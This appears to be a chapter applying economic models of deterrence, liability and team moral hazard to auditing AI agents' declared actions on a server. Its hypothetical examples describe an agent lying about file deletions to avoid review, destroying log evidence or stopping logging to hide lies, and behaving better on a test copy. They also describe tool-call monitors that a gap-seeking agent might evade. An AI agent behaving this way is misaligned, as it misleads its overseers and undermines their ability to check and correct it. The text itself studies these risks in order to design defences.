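Some lies are certain to come out, but too late for a penalty to matter. Suppose the clean-up agent declares "deletes only files that no program uses". It knows that the annual accounts program reads one of the files it plans to delete, but saying so would send the job to a reviewer. The lie will come out when that program next runs, perhaps eleven months later.

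### Effects that appear late

If the effect appears after *T* months and the agent values a loss next month at δ times the same loss today, it values the penalty at only δᵀ*F*. The principal may also have replaced the model by then, leaving nobody to penalize. If the model has a probability *s* of surviving each month, the penalty counts as (δ*s*)ᵀ*F*. The principal takes back the gain equally late, so the honesty condition becomes

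*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(δ*s*)ᵀ(*G* + *F*)).

Here are the required audit rates for a lie worth 10, with a penalty of 90, *d* = 0.8, δ = 0.95 and a 10% chance of replacement each month:

| Delay | Discounting only | Discounting and replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 month | 0.132 | 0.146 |
| 6 months | 0.170 | 0.320 |
| 12 months | 0.231 | 0.819 |
| 18 months | 0.315 | No rate is enough |

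It is unclear whether language models discount the future as people do. An agent that remembers nothing after tonight's job may give next year's penalty no weight. Training has a similar problem, because a developer who scores each run after an hour will reward any lie that takes a month to discover.

The company that operates the agent usually outlasts the model, so the principal can delay paying the company. If the gain from lying is a higher fee, and the principal pays that fee only once the effect is known, the delay reduces the gain and the penalty equally, and the required audit rate returns to 0.125. This does not work for gains that arrive immediately, such as the time saved by avoiding a reviewer.

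For those, the operator can deposit a bond with a third party, who returns it if no lie has been found by an agreed date. The money is still available as a penalty after the model has gone. But if the operator discounts by 1% a month, losing a bond of 90 in a year's time counts as a loss of only 80 today, and an honest operator loses about 10 while its money is tied up. Paying interest on the bond at the operator's discount rate solves both problems.

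Waiting longer to pay brings more evidence but costs more. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) derive the best time to pay from this trade-off. Suppose 60% of lies come out within a month, 80% within three months and 85% within a year. If a bond pays no interest and the discount rate is 1% a month, holding the bond for three months deters lying best, because the extra 5% of lies that come out by the end of the year don't make up for the delay.

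However, forcing everyone to defer pay can backfire. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014), by the same economists, examines proposals to make banks defer bonuses and claw them back. In the paper's model, an employee must both win business, which has immediately visible results, and be diligent, which can be judged only gradually. Mandatory deferral can increase or decrease diligence, depending on how important winning business is. An operator that earns its fees by finishing jobs quickly is in a similar position.

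### Harm greater than anyone can pay

Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full *judgment proof*. Such a party takes too little care and takes on activities it should avoid altogether. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can never lose more than the $100 million.

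Penalizing an act instead of the harm it causes can deter people with fewer assets. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell considers an act that brings a person 50 and causes harm of 1,000 one time in ten. A penalty that applies only after harm deters the person only if they have at least 500 to lose. If the authority penalizes the act every time, 50 is enough. Similarly, if an agent deletes a backup without declaring that it would, the deletion does no damage unless the server fails before the next backup. A principal that penalizes the mismatch between declaration and action can therefore deter operators that could never pay for the lost data.

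The principal could also refuse to deal with operators that have few assets, but this would exclude some whose work is worthwhile. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but causes only about $100,000 on average. A rule requiring assets of $2 million would shut out firms willing to pay for the average damage.

Compulsory insurance is less restrictive, since the premium depends on the average damage. However, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. A journal of declarations and effects could help if the insurer can read it and raise the premium after mismatches between the two.

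Another option is to extend liability to a richer party that can control the risk. For an AI agent, this party might be the model's developer, although the developer may have little control over the permissions an operator grants.

If none of this is enough, rules that apply before the action have to do more of the work. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares the two approaches. Under liability, a party takes care as if the harm were

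(probability of being sued) × (the harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller).

Someone with $30,000 in assets and an even chance of being sued can expect to pay only $15,000 for causing $100,000 of harm. Shavell notes that lawsuits are less likely when harm appears late, affects many people slightly or is hard to trace.

A rule that applies beforehand avoids this weakness, but the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each party is. It has to require the same care from everyone, which is too much for some and too little for others. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the party. The best rule on its own requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability changes the best rule as follows:

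| Assets | Probability of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best required spending if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | The rule | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both the rule and liability is best. The rule sets a modest minimum, and the threat of liability makes the more dangerous parties do more than that minimum. In the last row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule. By the same reasoning, a principal should rely more on fixed restrictions when its agents' operators have little to lose.

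### Checking before an irreversible action

If an action cannot be undone and could do more damage than anyone can pay for, the principal has to check it before the agent acts. Checking beforehand takes longer than auditing because it has to cover every such action instead of a sample. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 900 "small effect" actions on the server would take 150 hours, compared with 19 hours for auditing one in eight. If only 30 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, reviewing those would take five hours.

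The principal can shorten the list by making actions reversible. Instead of deleting files, the harness can move them to cheaper storage and erase them a year later. If the accounts program then fails, the principal can restore its file. This also removes much of the problem of delay, but it takes up some storage and is unsuitable for data that the principal is legally required to erase promptly.

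Physical barriers can also cost less than enforcing penalties. Shavell gives the example of a reservoir, where a fence may cost less than stationing police to catch polluters. Similarly, if an agent doesn't have permission to open the customer database, nobody needs to audit whether it deleted customer records.

The principal can also grant permissions in stages. It might let the agent delete 10 of the 400 files, check that everything still works, and then allow the other 390. The pause between stages must be long enough for damage to appear. If the accounts program runs once a year, a ten-minute pause won't show whether the deletions broke it.

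A program can do some of the checking. Nian and colleagues tested one that intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Researchers had selected the attacks, so an agent that looks for gaps in the rules could well get past it.

A trial run shows effects that are hard to see from the command's text. The harness copies the server, cuts the copy off from everything else, runs the command there and compares the files before and after. If the changes match the declaration, it runs the command on the real server. This catches honest mistakes as well as lies, but it can fail in several ways when the copy differs from the original:

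- The copy may not be isolated. The test environment in which Claude Code deleted a developer's live files contained pointers to the originals, so the trial itself did the damage.
- Other systems may be missing. If the accounts program runs on a different machine, deleting its file from the copy causes no visible failure.
- The real server may have changed since the copy. A directory that held only temporary files at noon may hold a customer's upload by one o'clock.
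- The agent may recognize the copy and behave better there. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

The last problem is smaller if the harness saves the exact command it tested and runs only that command on the real server, because the agent then has no further choice after the trial. The command could still be written to behave differently on the copy, for example by checking the machine's name, so someone needs to read any command that contains such a condition.

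These gaps limit how much a successful trial proves. Suppose a trial on a perfect copy would expose 95% of harmful commands, but for one in five harmful commands, the copy lacks what the command would damage. The trial then exposes only 76% of them. That may be enough to protect old log files, but the principal should still have a person review any command that could destroy the customer records.

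### When the agent can alter the evidence

An agent that can edit the records has another way to escape a penalty. Suppose hiding a lie costs the agent *k*, for example in time taken from its task, and lowers the detection probability from *d* to *d*₀. Someone notices the concealment with probability *t*, and the agent then loses *H*. Lying and hiding it does not pay if

*k* + *pd*₀(*G* + *F*) + *tH* ≥ *G*.

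If the agent can destroy all the evidence of the lie, *d*₀ is zero and the penalty for lying, *F*, drops out of the condition, so raising it has no effect. With *G* = 10, *k* = 1 and *H* = 90, the principal needs at least a 10% chance of noticing the concealment itself.

A larger *F* can give an agent more reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose an agent has deleted the wrong file, and an audit has a one in ten chance of exposing the mistake. With a penalty of 90, the agent would give up as much as 9 to hide it. With a penalty of 990, it would give up as much as 99. This is another reason to keep the penalty for prompt corrections small.

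Disabling the audit is more dangerous than hiding a single lie, because an agent that stops the logging service once can then tell sixty lies worth 10 each without leaving a record. The principal should therefore judge such an action by everything it could hide. Stopping a log, changing what it records or editing the list of protected files should always require a reviewer's approval, however small the declared effect.

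The harness should also block all actions while log records aren't arriving. Penalizing every gap in the log would be harsher on honest agents. If logs fail by accident for 1% of actions and each gap carries a penalty of 90, an honest agent would lose 0.9 per declaration on average. Pausing work until logging resumes delays the agent without treating the gap as misconduct.

Separate records raise both *k* and *t*, as long as the agent cannot reach all of them with the same password. The principal must set up these records before the agent acts because, as Nian and colleagues point out, an investigator cannot later add information that nobody recorded or better protect an old log.

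### Effects of several agents together

Two agents can make honest declarations that become false when both agents act. Suppose the customer records have a local and a remote backup, and two agents are each trying to free storage space. Both agents see both backups before either deletes anything. The first declares "deletes the local backup; one backup remains", and the second declares "deletes the remote backup; one backup remains". Each declaration would be true if the other agent did nothing, but if both go ahead, no backup remains.

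If losing both backups does damage of 100, it is unclear how much each agent should pay. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss by holding back, so each one's choice made a difference of 100. Charging each agent 100 would collect twice the damage, but splitting the damage would charge each only 50.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that this conflict is general when a principal can see only a team's joint output. If the members divide exactly what they produce, no division gives every member a reason to make the best effort.

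In a version with two agents, each can check its files carefully at a cost of 6, and each skipped check causes damage of 10. The principal sees only the total damage and divides it between them. If one agent skips its check, the damage is 10, and the principal cannot tell which agent was careless. To deter both agents from skipping, each one's share of that damage must be at least 6. The shares would then add up to at least 12, which is more than the damage, so at least one agent gains by skipping its check.

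Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains the proof the same way. Everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each member, but total pay can fall only by the value of the output lost.

The principal can solve this by collecting more in total than the damage. If each agent pays for all the damage, skipping a check always costs an agent 10 and saves it 6. Border's own example is a bonus that each member receives only if the team reaches the best possible output. That scheme is cheaper to run, but it has a second equilibrium in which both agents are careless, because if one is careless, the team will miss the target anyway and the other has no reason to be careful.

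Charging each agent for all the damage also gives the principal a bad incentive. It collects 20 whenever damage of 10 occurs, so it profits from accidents and might exaggerate or cause them. A third party should therefore keep the excess. Each agent must also have enough money to pay the full charge, and agents run by small operators may not.

More detailed evidence can make these charges unnecessary. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that an exact division can almost always work if the principal measures enough separate aspects of the output, even when each agent's losses are capped. The number of measures must exceed the agents' total number of choices divided by one less than the number of agents. Two agents with one choice each require at least three measures, while ten such agents require only two.

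On the server, the harness can record which agent ran which command. Attributing actions is harder when agents delegate. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent gives a task to another, which uses an outside tool that retrieves sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not who assigned the task or how the second agent chose the tool. Each declaration should therefore identify whoever requested the action.

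Working out afterwards which agent did what is unreliable. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell who wrote it. The method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text in groups of four to six agents, but only 21% to 24% in a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, which is not far from chance. The signal exists only in text, so it can't show which agent deleted a file.

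Knowing who deleted each backup does not prevent the loss, since neither agent lied. The harness can prevent it by handling the declarations one at a time. It approves the first deletion, reserves the remote backup so that no other agent can delete it, and then checks the second declaration against the new situation. The second deletion would no longer leave one backup, so the harness refuses it. For this to work, a declaration should state the conditions it relies on, as in "deletes the local backup, provided the remote one still exists".

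### Before or after

An audit after the action is enough if a penalty can deter lies and the principal can afford the honest mistakes. The first test is whether

*d*(δ*s*)ᵀ(*G* + *F*) ≥ *G*,

where *F* is the most that the agent or its operator can lose. If this fails, even auditing every declaration would not deter the lie. If it holds, the principal still needs an adequate audit rate and records that the agent cannot alter.

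The second test compares the cost of a prior review with the damage it would prevent. Suppose a review costs 2 and catches 80% of mistakes, and 1% of declarations are honestly wrong. If a mistake does 50 in damage, a review prevents 0.4 on average and is not worth its cost. If a mistake does 10,000 in damage, a review prevents 80 on average. A review is worth its cost when a mistake would do more than 250 in damage.

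Applied to the server, the two tests give:

| Action | What decides the matter | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting temporary files | A lie shows up at once, and mistakes do little damage | After, by sampling |
| Deleting files that "no program uses" | The truth may take 18 months to appear | Before, unless the harness keeps the files or holds a bond |
| Deleting customer records | One mistake could cost more than the operator owns | Before, with a human reviewer |
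| Stopping the logging service | The action removes the evidence for later audits | Before |
| Deleting one of two backups | Another agent may delete the other | Before, together with the other agent's declaration |

A prior check does not make the later comparison unnecessary, because the agent may still do something other than what the reviewer approved.
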